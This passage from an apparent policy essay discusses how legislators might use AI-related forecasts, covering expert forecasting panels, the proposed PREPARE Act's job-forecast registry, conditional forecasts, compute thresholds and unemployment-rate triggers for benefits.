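Nobody seems to have tested whether this would persuade executives to keep talking. It would not sway those who prefer to be vague because vague forecasts attract attention at no risk. Reporters may also drop the numbers and conditions. Axios' "could" became "will" in Fortune within eight months, and a 20% chance could easily be reported as "Amodei predicts mass unemployment". It would therefore help if companies published their forecasts in writing instead of giving them only in interviews.

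### Expert panels and conditional forecasts

A standing panel can answer new questions every few months, so legislators don't have to rely on the latest prediction from an executive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, which began in 2025, works this way. There is no public evidence that a government has changed a decision about AI because of the panel. Its forecasts may also underestimate AI progress, since both specialists and superforecasters expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

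The PREPARE Act would in effect create a government-run registry of job forecasts. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the Labor Department would have to forecast at least 15 AI-sensitive occupations two, four and eight years ahead, with ranges, and update the forecasts at least once a year. The bill also provides for evaluations and a public archive, so outsiders could check how often the real figures fell inside the ranges, as researchers did with the finance chiefs' forecasts.

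The grades would come slowly, though. The department would have 240 days to choose the occupations, so even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the first two-year forecasts probably couldn't be graded until late 2029. Adding six-month forecasts would give useful feedback much sooner. The department also has room to improve. According to Anthropic's study, the department's existing occupational forecasts usually get the direction right but add little to extending past trends.

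The bill also has the department ask the public how to measure the "value of information" from its forecasts, meaning the money a forecast saves or the harm it prevents by changing a decision (AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025)). In the benefits computers example, a new forecast that raised the chance from 5% to 10% would be worth nothing, because the state would repair the computers anyway. A perfect forecast would be worth $19 million on average, because 95% of the time the state could safely skip the $20 million repair.

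Legislators could also ask for forecasts of what would happen if a policy were adopted. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model of the American economy that lets people enter their own predictions about AI's abilities and see the economic effects (*What will our economic future look like?*). Gizmodo reports that in the model, unemployment stays within its normal range if AI raises growth up to twice the usual rate, but growth faster than any in history would hurt office workers' wages and job prospects. These forecasts depend on AI's abilities, but legislators need to know the effects of a law. No government or company appears to have changed a decision because of the model.

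Forecasters could give two probabilities of 10% unemployment by 2030, one if Wyden's bill passes and one if it doesn't. The two would probably be almost the same, which would show that the bill cushions job losses but doesn't prevent them. Amodei made a similar claim about safety in September, saying that slowing AI development by a year or two "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). He would have helped Congress more by estimating the risk with and without the delay. Two days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found legislators still divided over regulation.

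### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

An institution can also decide in advance what it will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. People can agree on this commitment even if they disagree about whether the threshold will ever be crossed, and nobody has to wait for a forecast's deadline to pass.

Such triggers have changed companies' decisions. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards against biological misuse to new models, following safety policies they had already published. The triggers didn't require proof that the danger was real, which makes sense when missing a real danger would do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

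AI companies' safety policies are weakened by the companies' power to choose the tests, judge the results and rewrite the policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A commitment that depends on competitors' behaviour is much less reassuring than a rule that binds every company.

Governments have mostly used computing power to decide when legal duties apply because it is easier to measure than a model's ability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model must normally assess and reduce the model's serious risks. California's SB 53 also uses a computing threshold. These duties apply without anyone having to make a forecast, but fixed thresholds become outdated. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as Amodei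 told the Senate in 2023, then after three years a developer could use an eighth of the computing power to build a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today.

The American government has also acted without a public threshold. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and it asked OpenAI to limit a new model family to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These actions were fast, but without a published rule, developers can't plan for such decisions and outsiders can't check whether the government treats every company alike.

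For jobs, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the government tie its response to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would prepare, for example with savings accounts and insurance against lower wages. At about 10%, it would extend benefits and might regulate how fast companies replace workers. Once unemployment exceeded historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and a basic income. The proposal doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down, and the company argues that any firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. Anthropic also writes in the framework that it can't confidently forecast AI's abilities "even a few years from now", but its chief executive's five-year forecast didn't include that caution.

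The unemployment rate is a familiar trigger for benefits, but it can fall because workers give up looking for jobs, as it did in November 2026. A program tied to that rate alone would have registered an improvement. Anthropic recommends also tracking wages, underemployment and labour force participation. American law has automatically extended benefits in states with high unemployment since 1970, but Anthropic notes that these triggers can take effect late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

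Wyden's 8.5% trigger could also be late. If unemployment rose from 4% at the speed of the 2007–09 recession, it would take about 20 months to reach 8.5%. Someone who lost a job in the first month would use up 26 weeks of benefits more than a year before the full 52 weeks became available, unless a smaller extension started earlier. A 6% trigger would help that person sooner, but it would also have taken effect in 2003, when unemployment reached 6.3% after a mild recession. Legislators choosing between the two triggers still have to guess how fast jobs might disappear.
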